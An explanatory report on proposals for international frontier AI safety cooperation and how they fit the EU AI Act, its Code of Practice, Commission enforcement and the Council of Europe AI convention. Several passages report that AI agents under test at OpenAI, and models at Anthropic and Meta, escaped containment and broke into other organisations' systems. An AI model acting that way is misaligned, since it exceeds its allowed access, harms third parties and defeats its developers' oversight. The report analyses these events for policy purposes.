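# Proposals for international cooperation on frontier AI safety and how they fit with EU law

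## Why governments want joint rules for frontier AI

International cooperation on frontier AI safety is the attempt by governments, companies and researchers in different countries to agree on how developers should test, secure and supervise the most capable AI models. The British government held the first summit on the subject at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Since then, states have signed declarations and companies have made public pledges. Several groups have also drafted treaties that would impose limits and inspections, but no state has signed one. The European Union is an unusual participant because it already has a binding law on these models, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), and because its founding treaties set out who may negotiate and sign for it.

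A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract or plan an experiment, and other companies can build products on top of it. "Frontier" is a policy term with no single legal definition, and the models it covers change over time. A frontier model from 2024 is unremarkable by 2026. Legislators need a more stable definition, so the AI Act uses its own category, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which covers frontier models.

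Very few organisations can build a frontier model, because training takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of money. The best-known developers are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI), and several others are Chinese. Europe has Mistral AI in France and little else near that level. The EU leads in regulating AI but has hardly any frontier laboratories, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, which relays reporting by Politico. To change this, European governments plan a public-private European Future AI Lab with more than €1 billion of initial funding, due to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. One EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to close the gap, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). For now,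 nearly every government worried about frontier models is dealing with companies based in another jurisdiction.

### How one country's risk reaches another

A company can train a model in one country, run it in data centres in another and sell access to it almost everywhere. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. An attacker who uses a model to find a flaw in common software can exploit it wherever that software runs. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) concludes that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

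National law helps with part of this. A government can set conditions for models that companies sell in its territory, wherever those companies are based. It has much less control over a model that a foreign company is still testing, and the trouble in the summer of 2026 came from models in testing.

In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had left their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software for other developers. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that some of their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the president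 of the European Commission gave such events as a reason to act.

Three leading developers failed to contain their own models, and this affected organisations that had not agreed to be involved. These failures are good evidence of weak containment, but much weaker evidence of the far larger harms that some employees of these companies began to warn of in September. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, said that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, a safety executive there, put the chance above 10 per cent. These are guesses by informed people, and governments have no measurements to compare them with.

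Within days Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk all called for slower development. Amodei repeated the call on 30 November in an essay in which he also announced a delay to the training of Anthropic's next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. He wants legislation because he thinks only law will bring about widespread compliance (quoted in UA.News, 2026, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*).

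The argument for joint rules does not depend on Amodei's motives, though there are reasons to discount his view: Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq eleven days before, and a large company may find it easier than a small rival to live with costly rules. A company that slows down alone loses ground to those that carry on, and states face the same difficulty with one another. Amodei's own case against a full pause rests partly on this difficulty. He does not want authoritarian states to get there first, as he explains in a passage reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A rule that also binds competitors puts each participant at less of a disadvantage, provided that each can tell whether the others are keeping it. This is why so many of the proposals mention verification (checking by others that a state or company does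 what it has promised).

Governments also have a more practical motive, because most of them cannot check what a developer tells them. Some, including Britain, have set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, but most have not. When EU ministers met on 1 December 2026, the Greek minister Dimitris Papastergiou argued that governments cannot let technology companies decide how much risk a society should bear. He proposed letting the EU's supervisor use the bloc's public AI computing centres for independent checks, according to Newsit's *Παπαστεργίου*. TASR's *Ministerstvo* reports that Slovakia backed shared testing capacity at EU level. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, went further and asked for an international agreement, according to Bede's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026).

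### From declarations to international organisations

International agreements vary widely in force. The weakest is the declaration, which commits its signatories politically but not legally. A government that ignores a declaration it has signed faces criticism and some loss of trust, but no court will hear a complaint. The September call, for example, asks for "mandatory" testing before a model's release, but it does not start a compulsory testing regime, create a UN agency or set technical thresholds, as noted in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

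A company pledge binds only the company that makes it, and usually only until the company rewrites it. Employees, customers and journalists can protest if the company breaks it. In some countries a regulator may treat a broken public promise as deception of consumers, depending on the promise. A pledge can still achieve more than a declaration, because the company making it controls the model. The Paris Declaration combines the two, with nine companies signing beside nine heads of state and government. The developers' promises include setting up ways to shut down models they control. They also promised to support independent evaluation (testing by qualified people outside the company that built the model) "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much of the judgment to the company. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI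 safety group, complained that the text is too weak.

Codes set out in more detail how a developer should behave, but their force depends on whether a law backs them. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for frontier models on 14 September 2026. A company that adopted it and then ignored it would be in the same position as one that broke a pledge. The EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. A signatory that departs from it loses this convenient way of proving compliance, but must still meet those duties or risk fines.

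A technical standard is a specification that a standards body writes and anyone may adopt. Some standards have legal weight under EU law. The Commission has published the reference to the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, on quality management, and a provider that applies it enjoys a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). This means the authorities start by assuming that the provider complies. Applying the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't apply it must prove its compliance some other way. The standard covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, not frontier models.

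A treaty is an agreement, whatever its title, that is binding under international law on the states (or organisations such as the EU) that consent to it. For most important treaties, a state must ratify after signing before it is bound. If a party breaks the treaty, the others can demand that it stop and repair the damage, and after a serious breach they may suspend their own obligations. They can go to an international court only if the party in breach has accepted that court's jurisdiction. Treaties rarely impose duties on companies directly, so each state has to impose them through its own law.

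An international organisation adds a permanent staff to a treaty. Its main advantage over a treaty alone is that someone other than a rival government looks for breaches and announces them. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the body that he and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, are proposing to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites under agreements with individual states. If its board finds that a state has broken its commitments, it reports the matter to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response. So even the strongest instrument here ultimately depends on what the major powers will accept.

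Stronger instruments are harder to agree on. The September call required almost nothing of its signatories, yet the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them at its launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A treaty with inspections would require far more of the same governments.

### The EU's institutions and its kind of law

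Seven EU bodies matter for this subject:

- The European Commission proposes EU laws, enforces some of them itself and usually negotiates with other states on the EU's behalf.
- The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.
- The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states, who advise on the AI Act and coordinate its application.
- The Council of the EU consists of national ministers, who adopt laws together with the Parliament and decide whether the EU opens talks on a treaty and concludes it.
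- The European Council consists of the heads of state or government, who set the political direction but pass no laws.
- The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, adopts laws with the Council and must consent to many international agreements.
- The Court of Justice has the last word on the meaning of EU law and can rule in advance on whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU's founding treaties.

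The Council of Europe is a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, and it has its own treaty on AI.

The AI Act is an EU regulation, which is adopted differently from a treaty between states and binds differently too. The Parliament and the Council adopt regulations, and in most fields the Council decides by qualified majority, so a government can be bound by a regulation it voted against. At the ministers' meeting of 1 December, for example, the Council approved its negotiating position on a regulation for mobile satellite services without Greece's agreement. Once in force, a regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, without a national law to implement it. It can impose duties on companies, including foreign ones that sell in the EU, and authorities can fine those that don't comply. A treaty binds only states that choose to join, and most treaties let them leave.

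International agreements can also conflict with EU law. An agreement that the EU concludes binds its institutions and member states, and the Court of Justice ranks it above regulations. A treaty on frontier AI that the EU had joined could therefore override any conflicting parts of the AI Act. A treaty that one member state signed alone could not do that, and EU law might forbid the state from signing it.

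### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

- 1–2 November 2023: 28 countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit.
- 21–22 May 2024: at the Seoul summit, 16 companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- 5 September 2024: the Council of Europe opens its convention on AI for signature.
- 10–11 February 2025: Paris hosts the AI Action Summit; the United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign its declaration.
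- 2 August 2025: the AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models begin to apply.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that agents under test broke into Hugging Face.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's powers to enforce the duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 20 September 2026: senior US and Chinese officials promise further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times.
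- 21 September 2026: Finland and Norway launch the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.
- 23 September 2026: the UN Security Council meets on AI.
- October 2026: Hungary puts forward a paper on frontier AI safety.
- 9 November 2026: leaders and companies sign the Paris Declaration, under the title "Paris Call" in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).
- 13 November 2026: EU leaders discuss AI in Dublin, the subject of Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026).
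- 18 November 2026: the AI Board meets under the Irish presidency, as recorded in European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).
- 30 November 2026: Amodei publishes his second essay on slowing down.
- 1 December 2026: EU digital ministers discuss AI safety in Brussels, and several call for a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

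### What a wider process could add

A country with no law on frontier models has little to lose from a joint rule, but the EU has more at stake because it already has such a law. After the December meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, pointed out that the AI Act bars providers from continuing to develop, sell or use a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable. She added that the Commission would use its enforcement powers to the full (Infostart, *Uniós biztos*, 2026). Few international texts are as strict. If the EU joined a weaker one, companies could present it as the reasonable standard for their obligations.

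Negotiation also takes time, which is why Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objected to the September call in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could restrain the leading companies today by enforcing European legislation and existing laws against computer intrusion. This is a strong objection to any process used as a reason to postpone enforcement. It has less force against a process that covers developers that stay out of the European market, models still being tested abroad, and incidents that a foreign government hears of first, all of which EU enforcement cannot easily reach. The text of each proposal has to be checked to see whether it does this, and whether it can add to EU law without contradicting or weakening it.

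## What the EU AI Act already requires of frontier developers

Companies that sell frontier models in the EU have had legal duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Just before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation published on 24 July and in force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but kept the August enforcement date for general-purpose models (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It also made two smaller changes that affect frontier developers, one to the legal status of codes of practice and the other to the AI Office's powers over products that developers build on their own models.

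Models already on sale in the EU before August 2025 have a longer grace period. Their providers (the Act's word for companies that develop a model and place it on the market) have until August 2027 to bring them into line. This matters less each month, because few people would still call models of that age frontier models.

### Which models count

Under the Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", as assessed with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Commission can also place a model in the category if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

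Because capabilities are hard to measure and open to dispute, the legislators added a numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high impact capabilities once the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 (10 trillion trillion) floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The count is cumulative, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

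Training compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, but a developer can calculate it before the model exists. As training methods improve, models reach the same capabilities with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models it should cover. It can also cover models that are no longer unusually capable. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary rule that the Parliament or the Council can veto.

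Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the two weeks can start before training ends. If the provider fails to do so, the Commission can designate the model anyway. The provider can dispute the presumption, but it has to prove that its model's capabilities do not create a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

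### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists duties that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. A provider must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. A company that publishes the weights of a frontier model therefore has the same duties as one that does not.

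Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. As set out in RGPD's *Article 55* and, for the last two, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, its sale or its use;
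- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The Commission's examples of such risks include developers losing control of a model, its use to launch cyberattacks or manipulate people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

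Article 55 defines these duties only broadly. It sets no test that a model must pass and no level of risk above which release is illegal. A developer also does not need a licence. It evaluates its own model and can release it after deciding that the remaining risk is tolerable, and the Commission can intervene afterwards.

The definition of a serious incident is also narrow, because it covers only harms that have already happened. The incident or malfunction must directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. On a strict reading, Article 55 therefore doesn't require a developer to report an agent that breaks out of a test and does no lasting damage, even though this is the kind of near miss that safety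 researchers would most like to hear about.

### The Code of Practice and its Safety and Security chapter

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes these general duties easier to apply. Independent experts drafted it, with Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake listed as chairs, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The chapter builds on an idea companies had already accepted at the 2024 Seoul summit, that a developer should write down its safety rules before it needs them.

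A signatory first adopts a safety and security framework, which describes how it will identify and analyse risks, which levels of risk it will accept, and what safeguards it will add as a model becomes more capable. The Code requires every signatory to look at four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The signatory then promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable under its own framework. On 1 December, Virkkunen warned that providers may not carry on with a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, which closely follows this part of the Code. Article 55 itself requires providers to assess and mitigate risk, so against a company that had not signed, the Commission would have to argue that carrying on with the model was a failure to mitigate.

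Before placing a model on the market, the signatory sends the AI Office a model report. The report describes the model's characteristics and how the signatory assessed and reduced the systemic risks, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The signatory must update the report as risks change. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so the signatory can release the model before officials have finished reading it.

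The report must also cover external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the Code, signatories should bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as test the model themselves. They are exempt if the new model is demonstrably as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exemption is understandable, since few organisations have the expertise to test, for example, whether a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen. But it also gives developers, who choose the evaluators, some room to avoid independent evaluation.

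On serious incidents the Code turns "without undue delay" into days, counted from when the signatory learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | within 5 days |
| Death of a person | within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | within 15 days |

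The reporting deadline starts to run once the company reasonably suspects that its model caused the incident. After the first report, the company sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). For general-purpose models, the two-day and five-day limits come from the Code, although some summaries, including BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, attribute them to the Act. A company that hasn't signed the Code is therefore bound only by the vaguer wording of Article 55.

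The five-day category partly closes the gap in the Act's definition, because breaking into another company's computers is a cybersecurity breach even if it destroys nothing. The Code's incident duties also apply throughout a model's life, including before its release, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* stresses. For signatories, the Code therefore covers more of the development process than the Act clearly does.

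### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code, with Meta as the notable exception, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were on the Commission's first list in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the big Chinese developers appeared on that first list. (A different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories, and the two are easy to confuse in press reports.)

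Under Article 55, signatories can use the Code to show that they comply until a harmonised standard exists. Meta has not signed the Code but has the same duties, so it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In practice, it must design its own safety process and persuade officials that the process is good enough.

Signing a code of practice does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act, though. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states this expressly and describes the codes as having limited legal effect. Only harmonised standards provide the presumption, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier described signatories as enjoying. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission must still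 assess whether a code covers the duties in the Act and publish the result. A signature may help a company that has broken the rules, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

The Code is also the easiest way for an international agreement to influence EU practice. Article 56 requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it encourages the drafting of codes. The Office must also encourage revisions to the codes as standards emerge. If several governments agreed on a common method for testing whether a model can evade its operators, the drafters could add it to the Code without new legislation. But they would not have to, and a code cannot reduce the duties in Article 55.

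### How enforcement works

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. The Commission acts through the AI Office, and the Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

Enforcement normally begins with a request under Article 91, in which the Commission asks a provider for the documentation it must keep or any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

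If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. This power is the closest thing in EU law to an inspection of a frontier model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without first suspecting a breach. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

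Article 93 gives the Commission its strongest powers. It can require a provider to comply with its obligations, or to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These measures are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. Before the Commission uses these powers, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make commitments the provider offers there legally binding.

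Fines under Article 101 go up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The 7 per cent maximum given in PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance* applies to AI practices that the Act bans outright. A provider can be fined for breaking its duties, and separately for refusing information, denying access to a model or disobeying a measure. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that refusing a request is an offence by itself. The provider has a right to be heard before being fined and can challenge the fine at the Court of Justice.

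The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, where the same company or group built both the product and the underlying model. For these systems, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, but only in the EU. Most frontier developers have a sales or policy office there and perhaps some engineers, but their training clusters and safety teams are mainly elsewhere.

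### Who may see what companies disclose

A developer that reports an incident or gives the AI Office access to its model discloses valuable and sometimes dangerous secrets. Articles 53 and 55 therefore apply the confidentiality rule in Article 78 to all information obtained under them. This rule protects trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it afterwards.

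Article 78 also limits information sharing between governments. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without one, the AI Office cannot forward a confidential incident report to London or Washington. Because the provision refers to "regulatory authorities", an AI safety institute that tests models but has no regulatory role may not qualify. General warnings are easier to share because Article 78 does not affect existing rights to issue them.

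### What the Commission has done so far

Before August 2026 the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. In spring OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament about the cyber risks of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman replied that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic agreed in June to share the model, as Stan recounts. The approaching deadline may have contributed to that decision, though it is hard to tell how much.

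The summer break-ins were an early test of the new powers. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials told Reuters on 31 July that they were in talks with the two companies. Both companies had already briefed the Commission by then.

The AI Office's first formal requests for information followed within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday. One group of requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

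Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. The rules on models contain no such option. Article 101 lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request among the grounds for a fine, so a developer that ignored a letter because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

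The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Virkkunen explained that some providers had not received requests because officials were already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In mid-September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also preparing its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on the companies' word, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays reporting by Heise.

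In October, at a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had begun enforcement and had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's incidents after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. No fine, withdrawal or formal finding against a frontier developer had become public by early December.

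The Commission made its first requests three weeks after its powers began, which is quick for an institution whose competition cases can take years. It is still slow compared with the companies, which may release several models in the time officials take to assess one. Critics who want the EU to enforce before it negotiates, such as Spielkamp, can fairly point out that the break-ins happened in July and that the public still knows of no action beyond questions.

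Part of the difficulty is hiring staff. The AI Office has advertised jobs at between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, while technical employees at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, told Transformer that these salaries would be good in almost any other sector but are not competitive in AI. Rigid EU rules also make hiring harder.

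The Commission has responded by recruiting staff and using outside expertise that it can't hire. It was adding staff to the AI Office as enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Its scientific panel has 60 independent experts, with Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission also set aside €9.08 million for contractors to help monitor compliance and assess model risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. That would pay for only a handful of the specialists whom the companies employ. The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still depends on the annual negotiation over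 the EU budget.

### Where the law stops

The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there. A developer that never offers its model in the EU has no duties under these rules, even if the model could do harm there. This limit has little practical effect on most American developers, because they want European customers. It is a more serious problem for models with downloadable weights. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, observes that files can still be copied across Europe's border, and cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a case in which a legal representative would have made little difference once copies were circulating. The Commission can order a recall, but it cannot collect every copy.

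The Act also does not cover national security. Article 2 leaves the member states' powers in this field untouched and excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells the same model to banks and to an army therefore still has duties for the commercial product. But if a government commissions a system only for its intelligence service, neither the government nor its supplier has any obligations to the AI Office for that system.

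The research exclusion matters most for the events of 2026. Article 2(8) excludes all research, testing and development on a model before its release from the Act's scope. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that models at that stage also fall outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. On this reading, a company could train a model far more capable than any on sale and use it internally for a year, with no duties under the AI Act until the first European customer gained access. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8) unless the company agrees to the evaluation.

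Other parts of the law support a wider reading. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and Article 52 can require notification during training. Neither rule would achieve much if duties began only at release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, even a model that a company keeps to itself counts as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for a product or service supplied to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that had an unreleased model write the software for its European chatbot might already meet this test. The Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses, but according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

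The wider reading is attractive as policy, but it relies heavily on the preamble and on guidance, which cannot override the plain wording of Article 2(8). The article's only exception is for testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, so it is hard to argue that the exception covers an agent's escape onto the internet. The wider reading is strongest for models that were already on sale in the EU when they misbehaved in a test, because Article 2(8) exempts only work done before release.

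Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagreed in October about whether the Act applied to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. By sending its requests, the Commission has claimed at least the right to request information. Only the Court of Justice can settle whether the Act applies, and it can do so only if a company refuses to answer or contests a fine. Until then, a developer can keep its most capable model in-house and argue that neither the reporting duty nor the Commission's right of access applies to that model.

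## How the EU joins a treaty: the Council of Europe convention on AI

The EU has gone through the full procedure for joining an AI treaty once, with the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024 and calls it the first legally binding treaty in the field. It has no rules specific to frontier models, so it matters mainly as a precedent. Before the EU could join, its institutions had to settle who could negotiate, who could sign and whether member states could also join, and a treaty on frontier AI would raise the same questions.

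### From mandate to ratification

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two main founding treaties, sets out how the EU makes international agreements. The Commission recommends opening talks, and the Council of the EU decides whether to authorise them and on what terms.

The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) reached the Council of the European Union in August 2022, seven weeks after the Council of Europe had told its AI committee to proceed with a binding text. In October, the EU Council's presidency was still offering governments two versions of the negotiating mandate, in the *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). Ministers adopted one on 21 November.

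That mandate, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), let the Commission negotiate only on matters within the EU's exclusive external competence, meaning those on which only the EU can conclude an international agreement. The Commission received negotiating directives and had to consult a working party of national officials regularly. All 27 member states also belong to the Council of Europe, so they had their own seats at the talks. The Council of the EU left them free to take part and did not settle whether they could ratify the convention themselves. It asked them to support the Commission under the principle of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), which obliges the EU and its members to help each other carry out tasks that flow from the founding treaties.

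Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined the negotiations, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers, according to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The Committee of Ministers, the organisation's governing body, adopted the convention on 17 May 2024.

The EU then needed a second Council decision to sign. The Council normally takes such decisions by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Governments voted in writing in August 2024, with 24 in favour and three abstaining, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024). In a statement attached to the result, the Commission objected that the Council was not entitled to lay down rules on who signs.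 It relied on a judgment of April 2024 (C-551/21), under which the Commission arranges the signature of agreements outside the common foreign and security policy. Věra Jourová, then a Commission vice-president, represented the EU at the ceremony in Vilnius, according to EEAS's *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention* (2024).

The EU's signature already had some legal effect, because Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. To be fully bound, the EU must "conclude" the agreement, its equivalent of ratification by a state. The European Commission asked the Council to do so in June 2025 in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

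At this stage the European Parliament can veto many agreements, including any that cover a field where it legislates jointly with the Council. Regulation of the single market, the legal basis for this convention, is one such field. Parliament can accept or reject the agreement but cannot amend it. It gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council adopted the final decision on 21 April, and the EU ratified the convention on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

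Nearly three and a half years passed between the mandate and ratification, including two years after the negotiations ended. This was an easy case, because the convention added little to what the AI Act already required and no government voted against signing it.

### Still not in force

By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. It is therefore not yet binding on anyone in early December 2026, since even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

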